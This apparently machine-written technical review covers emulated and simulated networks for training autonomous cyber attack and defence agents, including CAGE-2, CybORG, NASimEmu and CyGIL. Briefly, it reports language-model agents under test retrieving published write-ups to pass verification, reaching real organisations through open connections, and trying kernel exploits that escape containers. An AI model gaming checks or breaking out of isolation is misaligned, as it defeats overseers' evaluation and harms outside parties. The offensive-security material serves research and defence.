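# Emulated networks and datasets for training autonomous cyber agents

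## What a training environment for a cyber agent contains

An autonomous cyber agent is a program that attacks or defends a computer network by choosing its own actions. Engineers train and test these agents in artificial environments. Some of these environments are mathematical models, some are groups of virtual machines running real software, and some are single vulnerable programs with a secret hidden inside. Each must give the agent something to observe and actions to take, and must include a way to measure how well the agent did.

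*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) traces one attack on a network of eight machines: two public web servers, a time server, a database server, an internal web server and three workstations. An intruder exploits a flaw in the WordPress software on one of the public servers and gains a command shell. The defending program receives a single alert, which looks like the alerts that malformed requests have set off all morning. The program can wait, in which case the intruder guesses a weak password on the time server, finds database credentials there and copies the tables. It can isolate the server, which stops the intruder but also cuts off every user with an open session. Or it can reboot the server, which clears whatever the intruder keeps in memory but drops the same sessions. Other environments offer a stronger remedy, restoring the machine to a known safe state.

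Researchers call the defender the blue agent, the intruder the red agent and the ordinary users green agents. On this network the green agents are scripts that browse, log in for maintenance, move files and query the database. They make it harder for the blue agent to recognize an attack. For example, an administrator's routine health check produces a port scan that looks exactly like an intruder's reconnaissance. Without green agents, every alert would mean an attack, and the blue agent could learn to shut machines down without disrupting any users.

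The blue agent acts in five-second steps. At each step it receives an observation, which gives, for each machine, the number of new alerts, whether the machine is up, and whether anyone has touched a decoy. The agent then picks an action and receives a reward, a single number that falls when the intruder advances or users lose service. An episode lasts a hundred steps, or roughly eight minutes.

### The decision process

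The usual formal model of this loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a paper that grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, give it seven parts:

$$\mathcal{P} = (S, A, P, R, \Omega, O, \gamma)$$

| Part | What it is | On the eight-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | States: everything true of the network at one step | Which machines the intruder controls and with what privileges; what the users are doing; which services are up |
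| $A$ | Actions open to the blue agent | Wait, isolate, reboot, log in more detail, place a decoy |
| $P(s' \mid s, a)$ | Transition probabilities: the chance of each next state, given the present state and action | The chance that the intruder reaches the time server if the blue agent waits, or if it isolates the web server |
| $R$ | Reward at each step | Penalties for the intruder's progress and for lost user sessions |
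| $\Omega$ | Observations: every reading the blue agent could receive | Alert counts, machine up or down, decoy touched or not |
| $O(o \mid s, a)$ | Observation model: the chance of each reading, given the true state and the action | How often a compromised server raises one alert, and how often a healthy one does |
| $\gamma$ | Discount factor, between 0 and 1 | How much a stolen database fifty steps from now weighs against sessions lost now |

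The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1},$$

the sum of future rewards, each shrunk according to its distance. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a penalty a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. The true state of the network has this property by construction. A single observation usually lacks it, because one alert on the web server fits both a compromised machine and a clumsy request. The blue agent therefore does better if it keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state, and revises it at every step. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, give the rule, here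 in the notation of the table:

$$b_t(s') = \eta \, O(o_t \mid s', a_{t-1}) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a_{t-1}) \, b_{t-1}(s)$$

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief. The factor in front weights each state by how likely the new reading is in that state, and $\eta$ rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose that, before the alert arrives, there is a 2 per cent chance that the intruder holds the web server, and that a compromised server raises an alert in 50 per cent of steps and a healthy one in 5 per cent. The rule then raises the chance to $0.02 \times 0.5 / (0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.05)$, or about 17 per cent, so the alert is still far more likely to be a false alarm than a sign of an attack.

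Whether the defender should act on a 17 per cent chance of a breach depends on the rewards. In CAGE-2, the most widely used benchmark for defenders, the blue agent loses 1 point per turn for a breached server, 0.1 for a breached user machine, 10 when the attacker disrupts the main operational server, and 1 each time the agent restores a machine (Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2025, *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*). If the agent ignores a 17 per cent chance of a breached server, it loses an average of 0.17 points a turn, which after six turns adds up to more than the penalty for a restoration. This calculation leaves out the chance that the intruder spreads, which favours acting sooner, and the option of examining the machine first, which in CAGE-2 takes a turn but loses no points.

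Exact calculation of this sort works only for toy networks. Le and Stadler describe each of the 11 machines in their model of CAGE-2 by the attacker's level of access, the services running and the services that the attacker has scanned, which gives roughly $10^{39}$ possible states. They approximate the belief with a particle filter. The program holds a sample of possible states, runs each one step forward in a copy of the simulator, and keeps those that would have produced the actual reading. Du and Kiekintveld use a neural network with memory instead. Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, use a simpler method, adding a fading record of past alerts to each observation.

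### Two kinds of agent

Reinforcement-learning agents learn their policy by trial and error and pick every action from a fixed list, which can be long. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) counts 145 actions for the blue agent in CAGE-2, of which 143 pair a command with a machine and two apply to the whole network. Such an agent typically reads a fixed-length row of numbers and returns a number that stands for an action. Its environment must provide that numerical interface, a reward it can learn from, a quick reset and a very large number of episodes. The network must also keep its shape, since an extra machine lengthens both the row of numbers and the list of actions. Doppalapudi and colleagues trained their reinforcement-learning defender from scratch for each network size of 15, 100 and 1,010 machines. Sandoval and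 colleagues partly avoid this constraint by giving the agent a graph of the network, which can vary in size.

Language-model agents come with knowledge from their general training and typically work by typing commands into a terminal and reading the output. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacking agent an entry point, a set of objectives and the usual penetration-testing tools, with no script to follow. The environment has to respond to any command such an agent might type, including misspelt, pointless or unexpectedly clever ones, which in practice requires real operating systems and services. It also needs a final check that does not depend on the route the agent took.

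The two kinds overlap, because a language model can also choose from a list. In the experiments of Doppalapudi and colleagues, the models could place a decoy, isolate a machine or do nothing. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, connected language models to a simulator built for reinforcement learning. They had to add an adapter that turned the simulator's numerical observations into sentences, parsed each reply into a legal action and put the agent to sleep for a step when the parsing failed. They also had to define the action names. Before they did, a model took "Remove" to mean disconnecting the machine, when it means deleting malicious processes.

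### What runs in a simulator, an emulator, a range and a live system

A simulator runs no real operating systems or services. It stores a description of the network and computes what each action would change. An emulator runs real operating systems and services on virtual machines or in containers (lighter packages that share one host's operating system), cut off from production use. CybORG, a training environment from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, has both, so its developers define every action twice (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021). They define it as a set of preconditions and a change of state for the simulator, and as a command that a real tool executes on a real machine for the emulator. Developers therefore specify the transition probabilities $P$ in a simulator, while in an emulator $P$ results from how the software behaves.

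A cyber range is an emulated network together with the tools to deploy it, attack it, record what happens and reset it. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the defence company Thales. Its machines are containers, scripts simulate the actions of both the staff and the intruder, and a recording pipeline turns the captured traffic into labelled data. Many writers use the term more broadly. According to *A next-generation platform for Cyber Range-as-a-Service* (2021), the US standards institute NIST also counts pure simulations and ranges laid over real networks as cyber ranges.

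A live system is a computer or service that people outside the test are using. Du and Kiekintveld describe training in an "operational network", a term that could be mistaken for a live system but here means an emulator. It runs real web servers, a real database and real exploits, while scripts act as its users and attackers.

Training a defender on the live network is impractical, even though the match would be perfect, because its mistakes would do harm and it needs too much practice. Reinforcement learning improves by making mistakes, which here could mean isolating a payroll server or leaving an intruder alone. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training takes thousands to millions of rounds, each starting from a known state, and nobody can reset a working company network that often. Le and Stadler's training runs each took 40,000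 episodes of 100 steps. At five seconds a step on a single network, one run would take about 230 days, not counting resets. The network would also need a steady supply of attacks, most of which its owner would have to stage. Even emulators can be too slow. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports training its defenders in a simulator for that reason and keeping the virtual network for the final test. Real networks are used later, if at all. Oesch and colleagues describe CASTLE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that requires developers to show their trained agents working on part of an existing network.

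### Fidelity, verification and isolation

A training environment needs fidelity, verification and isolation. Fidelity is how closely the environment matches a real network in the respects that affect the agent's decisions and results. Verification means checking automatically whether the agent did what its designers wanted. Isolation means that nothing the agent does reaches a live system.

A simulator makes scoring and containment fairly easy. It stores the state of every machine in variables that the scoring code can read, and the agent's actions only change variables, so they cannot break into real systems. But a simulator is less realistic than an environment that runs real software. With real software, the state of each machine is spread across disks and processes, so designers need an agreed sign of success. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted secret strings, called flags, on some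 of their networks, and on others they counted the machines over which the attacker had gained full control.

The demands also conflict. A language-model agent examining a suspicious file may find that the server lacks the right tool. A company analyst would download it, so a faithful environment would have a connection to the public software repositories. Isolation rules out that connection, because a channel that can carry a download request can also carry an attack. In 2026 agents under test did reach real organisations. An open connection also weakens verification, since the agent may find a published solution to the exercise and submit that; Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues observed agents retrieving such write-ups. Designers can put a copy of the repositories inside the isolated environment, but then the agent has only the software they thought to copy.

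### From exercises for people to tasks for language models

Cyber ranges began as training grounds for people. *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (2020) reports that military cyber-warfare ranges existed before the US National Cyber Range, though little about them was public. A 2013 survey by Davis and Magrath, cited in *Recommendations for Model-Driven Paradigms for Integrated Approaches to Cyber Defense* (2017), found that ranges were used mainly for training. Exercises for people still take a lot of work to prepare. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that expert attackers spent up to 30 person-months preparing two attack paths for one three-day exercise in 2025. A person can learn something from one such scenario, but a reinforcement-learning agent needs thousands of runs. In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, an early case of programs replacing people, automated systems found flaws, patched their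 own machines and competed against each other on a purpose-built network with no outside connection.

Researchers then built environments called gyms, after OpenAI's standard interface for reinforcement learning. When Standen and colleagues introduced CybORG in 2021, they compared it with eleven earlier environments or groups of environments. Most offered either simulation or emulation, and few could be used to train a defender. CybORG became the basis of the CAGE challenges, public competitions to build the best defending agent, or blue agent. According to *CybORG++* (2024), the first two challenges had a single defender, and the third and fourth had teams. CAGE-2 attracted the most work, with more than 35 published methods by Le and Stadler's count. *CybORG++* also reports bugs in CAGE-2: a decoy misidentified as a different one, rewards that only certain exploits triggered, and attacks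 that never appeared in the blue agent's observations. These bugs may account for part of the score of a defender trained on the original version.

Language models led to a different kind of environment, the executable task, usually based on capture-the-flag contests, in which a player breaks into a vulnerable system to find a hidden flag. Collections such as Cybench and NYU CTF Bench use these puzzles to test agents, which soon became much better at solving them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, several of whom work for companies that sell security agents or cyber ranges, cite a rise in solve rates from 6 per cent to over 75 per cent within twenty months, and a score of 93 per cent on Cybench for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They ran their own tests on whole networks instead. On MHBench, an open-source range, their attacker captured 67 of 164 flags across eight scenarios with no defender.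 On two of the networks where it had captured every flag, it captured none after the researchers added a language-model defender in the best of the placements they tried.

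## Choosing between simulation and emulation

The choice between a simulator and an emulator depends mostly on what the agent has to decide and how much practice it needs. Hicks and colleagues advise developers to write down the problem before they pick software. Their specification covers the network layout, the role of each machine, the services that must stay up, the assets to protect, the attacker's likely goals and methods, and what the defender can and cannot do. It also covers uncertainties, such as changes in the layout or the mix of attackers, because the agent will have to cope with them.

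The developers then shrink the problem to a "minimum viable" one, with fewer machines and actions and simpler users and attackers, but the same decision structure. On the eight-machine network of the previous section, the decision might be when to isolate the public web server after an ambiguous alert. A reduced version could omit the workstations and the internal web server. It would still need an intruder who takes several steps to reach the database, harmless requests that set off the same alerts, and users who lose their sessions when the server goes down. Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler have reduced network defence much further, to two actions, "continue" and "stop", where "stop" means the defender intervenes.

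The next task is to estimate how many steps the training will take. The number varies with the learning algorithm, the number of actions and the variety of networks, so a short trial in a crude simulator is the best guide. Published runs at least give the order of magnitude. Le and Stadler's runs on CAGE-2 took 4 million steps each. *NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) describes training runs of about 41 million steps for attacking agents, and Oesch and colleagues trained defenders for 100 million steps on an extended CAGE-2 with ten subnets.

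### What the steps cost

Suppose that training takes $N$ steps of $t$ seconds each, in $E$ episodes that each need $r$ seconds to reset, and that the developers run $k$ copies of the network side by side. One training run then takes

$$T = \frac{N t + E r}{k}$$

seconds. Two million steps at 30 seconds each come to 60 million seconds, or about 694 days, on one emulated network, even if resets take no time at all. On 100 copies the same run takes about 7 days. If the episodes last 100 steps and each reset takes five minutes, the single network needs another 69 days. Researchers also have to repeat their training, because results vary with the random starting values, and five runs on the 100 copies would take about five weeks.

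Thirty seconds is a reasonable guess for a step on real machines. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) reports a session of just over 8,000 steps that took 35.5 hours, or about 16 seconds a step including resets. A simulator is several orders of magnitude faster. Janisch and colleagues ran their 41 million steps in about 20 hours on two processor cores, or roughly 570 steps a second. At 30 seconds a step, the same training would take 39 years on one emulated network.

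Running more copies of an emulated network in parallel shortens training but needs more hardware. Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026), in *The MAL Simulator*, used an emulated network of 37 virtual machines in the Swedish cyber range CRATE, so 100 copies would need 3,700. They found the range too slow for training and wrote a simulator of the network instead. Sahu, Paul and Macwan (2026), in *Network- and Device-Level Cyber Deception for Contested Environments Using RL and LLMs*, had the same problem with the emulated power-grid network they built, which carried real industrial control traffic. One episode could take 15 to 20 minutes, and they never completed the training there. At that pace, one of Le and Stadler's runs, which had 40,000 episodes, would take 417 to 556 days.

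Li and colleagues trained attacking agents entirely in an emulator, but they used a network of only nine machines with 16 types of action, and each agent took 7 to 20 days to train. Drašar, Ruman and colleagues (2024) therefore slightly overstate the case in *The Road Towards Autonomous Cybersecurity Agents* when they conclude that the number of runs reinforcement learning needs is reasonably achievable only in simulation.

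An agent that needs no training in the environment requires much less emulator time. A ready-made language-model agent that plays 100 test episodes of 20 minutes keeps one emulated network busy for about 33 hours. Such an agent needs real software anyway, so an emulator is the natural choice. But developers still have to build the emulator. Oesch and colleagues estimate that creating an experimental environment from scratch can take a year or more, and they consider emulators harder to write than simulators because every action has to work on actual machines.

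### What runs in the main environments

Before building a new environment, developers can check whether an existing one keeps the decision structure they need. The table compares six environments by what they run and what they leave out.

| Environment | What runs in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Yawning Titan | Simulator: a graph of connected nodes, each with a probability that an attack on it succeeds | The services and software on each machine |
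| PrimAITE | Simulator: nodes with preset patterns of user and attacker activity, and rules about which information must flow between them | Users and attackers simulated as agents in their own right |
| CybORG (CAGE-2) | Simulator: machines with processes, open ports, user accounts and sessions | A published emulator; a documented way to add new networks |
| Cyberwheel | Simulator: a graph of routers, subnets and machines, with simulated intrusion detectors. Emulator: virtual machines | Attackers that learn |
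| NASimEmu | Simulator: machines with an operating system and a list of services. Emulator: virtual machines with real exploits | A defender; stolen passwords; firewall rules for individual ports |
| CyGIL | Emulator: Windows and Linux virtual machines and a real attack tool. Simulator: a table of outcomes counted from the emulator's logs | In the simulator, any outcome that the logs do not contain |

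CybORG's developers described a simulator and an emulator in 2021, but Janisch and colleagues report that the developers never published the emulator and later confirmed by email that they had stopped developing it. Anyone who trains a defender on the public version therefore has no matching emulator to test it in.

Accounts of Cyberwheel also differ on what its defender can do. Nyberg and colleagues describe a defender that can only add and remove decoys. *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues, 2024), by Cyberwheel's developers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lists five actions: deploying, isolating and removing a decoy, and isolating and restoring a machine. They may refer to different versions of the software. The difference matters because a defender limited to decoys never has to weigh an intrusion against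 lost service.

The simulators Yawning Titan and PrimAITE come from Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), a research programme of the British defence laboratory Dstl. ARCD also produced two more realistic environments. Imaginary Yak is a closed-source emulator that runs on containers and virtual machines, and PalisAIDE combines virtual machines with physical hardware. One aim was to train an agent in PrimAITE and move it to PalisAIDE. Hicks and colleagues cite a 2025 conference paper by J. Short that reports some success, after considerable engineering to deal with the differences between the two.

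### Fast simulators and their quirks

An abstract simulator lets researchers try an idea, discard it and try another in the same afternoon. It also makes it practical to repeat training runs. Six runs in Li and colleagues' emulator would take between 6 and 17 weeks, while six runs in the simulator they derived from it take less than three hours.

A fast simulator can also provide many different networks. Janisch and colleagues ran 256 simulated networks in parallel to compare two designs of attacking agent. The first took as input a list of up to 30 machines in a fixed order, and the second applied the same small calculation to every machine, however many there were. The two did about equally well on the kinds of network they had trained on. The second did better on networks of a different size and layout, a difference that a test on a single network would have missed. It had about 4,700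 adjustable parameters, compared with 77,000 for the first.

The drawback of simulation is that an agent learns whatever earns reward, including regularities that exist only in the simulator's code. Hicks and colleagues call these simulator artefacts, and warn that an agent that learns from them may score very well in training and then behave poorly and unpredictably on a real network. Some artefacts are bugs. Besides the faults in CAGE-2 already mentioned, *CybORG++* reports a decoy that nobody can remove from a machine and exploits that fail on machines where they should work. A defender trained there could learn to leave certain machines unguarded because a bug keeps the simulated attacker from breaking into them.

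Other artefacts come from simplification. Li and colleagues point out that a human attack team may choose between more than ten ways of exploring a network, each relying on different configurations, while many simulators have a single action called "network discovery". An agent trained with that single action does not learn which method to use. Nyberg and colleagues built their simulated networks from a software inventory of the real machines. The inventory did not list vulnerabilities, so they assumed one on every machine, which means an attacker trained on those networks never encounters a machine without one.

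The developers of Cyberwheel tried to extend CAGE-2 before writing their own environment. According to Hicks and colleagues, the developers found six faults in CAGE-2: a network layout that was hard to change, an inadequate attacker, no emulator, no tools for visualizing an episode, observations that scaled badly to larger networks, and dead code. By default, the CAGE-2 defender also sees everything the attacker does, which no real monitoring system would provide.

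*CybORG++* keeps the design of CAGE-2 but provides a debugged version and a lightweight rewrite called MiniCAGE, which simulates many networks at once on a single processor. The advertised speed-up is up to a thousandfold. In the paper's timing tests, MiniCAGE was about 15, 65, 950 and 800 times as fast as the original at four different workloads. The 950-fold figure is for 100 parallel runs, so someone who runs one episode at a time should expect a much smaller speed-up. MiniCAGE also merges the various decoys into one action per machine, which always places the strongest decoy available, so the defender no longer learns which decoy to choose.

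To check that the rewrite behaves like the original, the team paired each of three scripted defenders with each of two scripted attackers and ran every pair for 500 episodes in both versions. The average rewards matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 1.00. This is good evidence that the versions behave alike for those six pairs, but a learning agent may still find combinations of actions that no script tries and where the two versions differ. The test also compares one simulator with another, so it doesn't measure whether either resembles a real network.

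Hicks and colleagues recommend comparing the simulator with real software early, to check that the same actions are possible in both and lead to similar observations, state changes and rewards. They are wary of custom simulators of medium realism, which can be complicated to build and still get the network's behaviour wrong. Several groups have instead joined a fast simulator to an emulator, so that agents can train in the simulator and run against real software in the emulator.

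### One interface over two hand-built versions

The most direct way to combine simulation and emulation is to write both by hand and give them the same interface. The agent then sends the same actions and receives observations in the same format, whichever version is running. Standen and colleagues mention CyAMS, an early system from 2016, whose developers spread malware through a simulation and an emulation and compared the results. NASimEmu applies this approach to training agents.

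In NASimEmu, an agent might choose to exploit the WordPress software on a particular machine. The steps are then as follows.

1. In the simulator, the program checks whether a path to the machine exists and whether it runs the vulnerable service. If so, it changes the agent's level of access and returns the new observation.
2. In the emulator, a translation layer turns the same choice into a command for Metasploit, a standard penetration-testing tool on the attacker's virtual machine.
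3. Metasploit runs the exploit against the real service. If the target lies deeper in the network, the tool routes its traffic through machines that the agent already controls.
4. The translation layer reads the resulting logs and rebuilds the observation in the simulator's format.

A single command also converts the description of a simulated network into a set of virtual machines. The catalogue has only six services, five of them exploitable, and one way to gain higher privileges on Linux. Each addition requires an installation script, a way to detect the service and a translation in both directions.

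Janisch and colleagues tested the transfer from simulation to emulation once. They trained an agent in the simulator and then ran it on an emulated network of ten machines, hosted on one ordinary computer. Within 17 steps it had broken into the entry server, explored two subnets, picked a machine whose database suggested valuable contents, and recovered the secret file. Unlike in the simulation, connections sometimes dropped and exploits sometimes failed for no visible reason. The agent coped by retrying, usually with the same action, because it had no memory and a failed action left its observation unchanged.

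One successful run on one network shows only that the simulator's simplifications did not stop this agent on this task, though the authors take it as verification that the simulator is realistic. The agent's recovery from failed exploits was also partly luck. The authors suggest adding memory to future agents, but an agent that remembers a failure it never met in training might abandon an exploit that would have worked the second time. They list other simplifications, including that an exploit in the simulator works whenever the service is present, although a real service may have been patched, and that firewalls block either all traffic between two subnets or none.

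Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues designed Cyberwheel along similar lines, but for defenders. Text files describe the routers, subnets, machines and services, and a generator can produce networks of various sizes. When the simulated attacker acts, the program creates a basic alert with the source, target and technique. Simulated detectors then drop some alerts, distort others and add false ones before anything reaches the agent. This is similar to how a company's monitoring tools work, and the agent does not have to read the raw state of the network.

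Cyberwheel takes its attacks from Atomic Red Team, a public library that pairs known attack techniques with the commands that carry them out. The simulated attacker may use a technique only if it suits the target's operating system, belongs to the current stage of the attack and exploits a flaw that the target has. Because each technique comes with its commands, the emulator can in principle carry out the same attack. The emulator runs on Firewheel, a testbed from Sandia National Laboratories, with separate modules that convert the network description, send commands to the virtual machines and turn logs into observations. In 2024 the developers had trained a decoy-placing defender in the simulator but listed the transfer to the emulator as future work. Cyberwheel's design is more realistic than NASimEmu's on the defender's side, but there is less evidence that agents trained in its simulator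 can work in its emulator.

### A simulator generated from the emulator's logs

Writing everything for both the simulator and the emulator is laborious, and the two versions can become inconsistent. The Cyber Gym for Intelligent Learning (CyGIL), from Canada's defence research agency, avoids this by generating the simulator automatically from recordings of the emulator. Li and colleagues tested it on an emulated company network of nine machines in four subnets. The attacker starts with malware on one machine and tries to take over the domain controller, the server that manages all the accounts. It acts through CALDERA, an attack tool that human teams also use. The attacker earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses at least one point per step for each machine on which the malware is active, and loses eight for an action that lacks a required input, such as a password it hasn't found yet.

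While the agent acts in the emulator, the system records each action $a$, the observation $o$ before it and the observation $o'$ after it. The simulator's transition probabilities are simply the recorded frequencies:

$$P_a(o, o') = \frac{C(a, o, o')}{\sum_{x} C(a, o, x)}$$

Here $C(a, o, o')$ is the number of times that action $a$ turned observation $o$ into $o'$, and the sum runs over every observation $x$ that was recorded after action $a$ from observation $o$. To simulate a step, the simulator looks up the action and the current observation and draws one of the recorded results at random, in proportion to how often each occurred. Suppose an agent tried to guess a password 40 times from the same observation. Thirty attempts changed nothing, eight yielded an ordinary user's password and two yielded an administrator's. The simulator would produce these results with probabilities of 0.75,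 0.20 and 0.05.

After 40 attempts, the true chance of an ordinary password could still plausibly lie anywhere from 0.10 to 0.35. A result that occurs 2 per cent of the time has a 45 per cent chance of never appearing in those attempts, in which case it would be impossible in the simulator.

The table also has no entry for an action that the agent never tried from a given observation, so CyGIL returns the result that its designers consider most likely. For an attacker, this is usually the same observation as before, because most attack commands fail when their preconditions are missing. The agent receives no new information and often incurs the higher penalty, so training steers it back towards actions that the logs cover. It can still discover new attacks, but only by joining recorded steps in a new order.

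Li and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is much weaker for defenders. If the log contains no case of isolating a certain server, and the simulator responds as though nothing had happened, the defender will learn that isolating the server is useless. Using observations in place of the network's true state creates another problem for defenders. An alert can come from a healthy server or a compromised one, so the counts mix the two cases in the proportion that occurred during recording, and that proportion changes once the agent behaves differently.

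The method worked well for the attacker. Training in the emulator took 7 to 20 days, depending on the algorithm. In the generated simulator, three standard algorithms found the best attack in about 6, 17 and 26 minutes on average. A companion paper, *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023), describes a simulator based on 157,000 recorded steps. All the agents trained in it then carried out the best attack in the emulator, over more than 50 test episodes.

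These training times exclude the time spent recording data in the emulator, which at first took about as long as training there would have. Ten days of recording random actions did not produce a usable simulator. A log from a complete training session did, presumably because a learning agent gets far enough into the network to record the later stages of the attack. The researchers therefore alternated between the simulator and the emulator.

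1. They trained an agent in the emulator for 35.5 hours. Its average reward per episode rose from −912 to −0.9, still far from the best possible 92.
2. They generated a simulator from that log and trained a new agent in it for 29 minutes, which raised the average reward to 26.5.
3. They put this agent into the emulator for about an hour. Because it was better at the task, it recorded more useful steps.
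4. They added eight episodes from the emulator to the log, generated a new simulator and trained an agent from scratch. After four minutes it had found the best attack.

The whole process took about 37 hours, and the final agent carried out the best attack in all 50 test runs in the emulator. This is strong evidence that the simulator reproduced the parts of the emulator that mattered for this attack. But the tests used the same network that had supplied the data, and another network would need its own recordings. The simulator saves the most work afterwards, when researchers can change the rewards or try another algorithm without going back to the emulator.

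### Estimating a few probabilities

Hammar and Stadler also start from an emulator, but they use it to measure a few quantities for a much simpler model. According to Nyberg and colleagues, Hammar and Stadler's platform, the Cyber Security Learning Environment, emulates the target system, collects measurements such as the number of alerts, and uses them to estimate the probabilities of a decision process. In the version with the actions "continue" and "stop", the state includes little more than whether an intrusion is under way.

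The estimates again come from counts. Experimenters who launch the attacks themselves know the true state $s$ at every step, so they can count how often each reading $o$ occurs in each state, and how often each action $a$ leads from one state to the next:

$$\hat{O}(o \mid s) = \frac{n(s, o)}{n(s)}, \qquad \hat{P}(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{n(s, a, s')}{n(s, a)}$$

Suppose the emulator runs for 1,000 steps without an intruder and produces alerts in 50 of them, then runs for 200 steps with an intruder and produces alerts in 100. The estimated alert rates are 5 and 50 per cent, the figures used in the previous section to calculate a 17 per cent chance of a breach. The same method gives transition probabilities. If the defender waits during those 200 steps and the intruder moves to another machine in 20 of them, the estimated chance of a move is 10 per cent per step. At 30 seconds a step, the 1,200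 steps take ten hours on one emulated network. The simulator can then generate millions of steps from the estimates.

This kind of calculation also shows where more data would help. With 200 steps recorded during an intrusion, the alert rate could easily be 43 or 57 per cent, which would change the 17 per cent estimate to about 15 or 19. The false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 3.6 to 6.4 per cent, which would change the estimate to about 22 or 14. Recording more steps without an intruder would therefore help more here, even though the log already contains five times as many of them as intrusion steps. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because alerts tend to come in bursts and neighbouring steps are not independent.

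If the experimenters never tried an action in some state, both counts are zero and the formula gives no answer. They can run the missing case in the emulator, which is feasible when the model has two actions and a handful of states. Otherwise they have to supply a value. A common statistical remedy is to add a small number $\alpha$ to the count of each of the $K$ possible results:

$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{n(s, a, s') + \alpha}{n(s, a) + \alpha K}$$

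With no data, this adjustment makes every result equally likely, an assumption that only new recordings can correct. The same adjustment is useful for readings. If a burst of 60 alerts never occurred during recording, the unadjusted model gives it a probability of zero in every state. A defender that encounters such a burst cannot update its belief, because the update rule would divide by zero.

A model this small can help a defender decide when to intervene, but not which machine to isolate. Each extra machine or action multiplies the number of cases to record. CAGE-2 has 145 actions and some $10^{39}$ states, far too many to cover by counting unless the designers assume that similar machines behave alike. For defence problems of that size, a hand-written simulator regularly checked against an emulator is still more practical.

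## Building the network and adding users and attackers

Developers who choose an emulator start with an inventory of the network they want to copy. For each machine, they list the operating system, the installed software and its versions, the running services, and the accounts that can log in. They also note which subnets can reach each other and which tools monitor them. A company's asset database supplies much of this but rarely records the bad habits that attackers exploit, such as an administrator using one password on five servers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran a language-model attacker through two professional exercises from the company CYBER RANGES. Nearly every move between machines relied on default or reused passwords, or on login details left in files. A copy with the right software but strong new passwords would have blocked most of those moves.

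Developers with no real network to copy can work from incident reports. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) bases part of MHBench on such reports. In the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, the attackers exploited a known flaw in two web servers, found unencrypted passwords on one of them and copied data from 48 databases. A six-machine version of this network has two web servers and four databases. It uses a different flaw in the same web software, and stolen login keys instead of passwords. The attacker still has to break into a web server, search it for credentials and use them to reach the databases.

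### Topology and subnets

The network's layout determines how many steps an attack takes. Hürten and colleagues describe a range with an outer subnet, which has five users and two machines that the intruder already controls, and an inner subnet, which has the file server, the name server and the internal websites. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built networks in which the attacker has to break into three machines in a row, each in a deeper subnet. Between 24.5 and 47.0 per cent of the runs in which a language-model agent got into the first machine still failed to complete the path, although a test with one vulnerable machine would have counted them all as successes.

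Developers need to test that the firewalls allow the intended connections and block the others. On the eight-machine network, the intruder is supposed to reach the database through the time server, so the database must accept connections from the time server and refuse them from the attacker's own machine. If someone forgets a blocking rule, every service still works, and the only symptom is that attackers finish suspiciously fast. *ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026) automates this check. For each step that depends on an earlier break-in, the software confirms that the connection succeeds from the intermediate machine and fails from a sample of others.

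### Virtual machines or containers

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, processes and hardware, while a container uses its host's kernel. A kernel exploit run inside a container therefore attacks the computer that runs the range, and whether it works depends on that computer's kernel version. Agents do try such exploits. On a 30-machine network in MHBench, the attacking agent used by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to exploit a flaw in OverlayFS, part of the Linux kernel, and switched to guessing passwords when that failed.

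Windows networks are another reason to use virtual machines. Most companies manage their Windows accounts through Active Directory, which runs on servers called domain controllers. An attacker who takes over a domain controller can copy the whole company's password data, as the agent did in both CYBER RANGES exercises. Containers are a poor fit for domain controllers, so developers run these servers on virtual machines. Developers can also start from a ready-made network such as GOAD, a deliberately vulnerable Windows domain. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes GOAD as closer to a real company's Active Directory than the other testbeds it compares.

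The main advantage of containers is that they use fewer computing resources than virtual machines. The attack and defence machines in the CYBER RANGES experiments each had two processors, 8 gigabytes of memory and 41 gigabytes of disk. Thirty virtual machines of that size would need 240 gigabytes of memory for a single copy of the network. A container needs only the memory that its own programs use, and it usually starts in seconds. Hürten and colleagues built their range from containers and can run several copies of it at once.

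Many networks need both containers and virtual machines. On the eight-machine network, the web servers, the database and the time server could be containers, as long as the attack does not involve the kernel. The three workstations would have to be virtual machines if they run Windows.

### Services, vulnerabilities and monitoring

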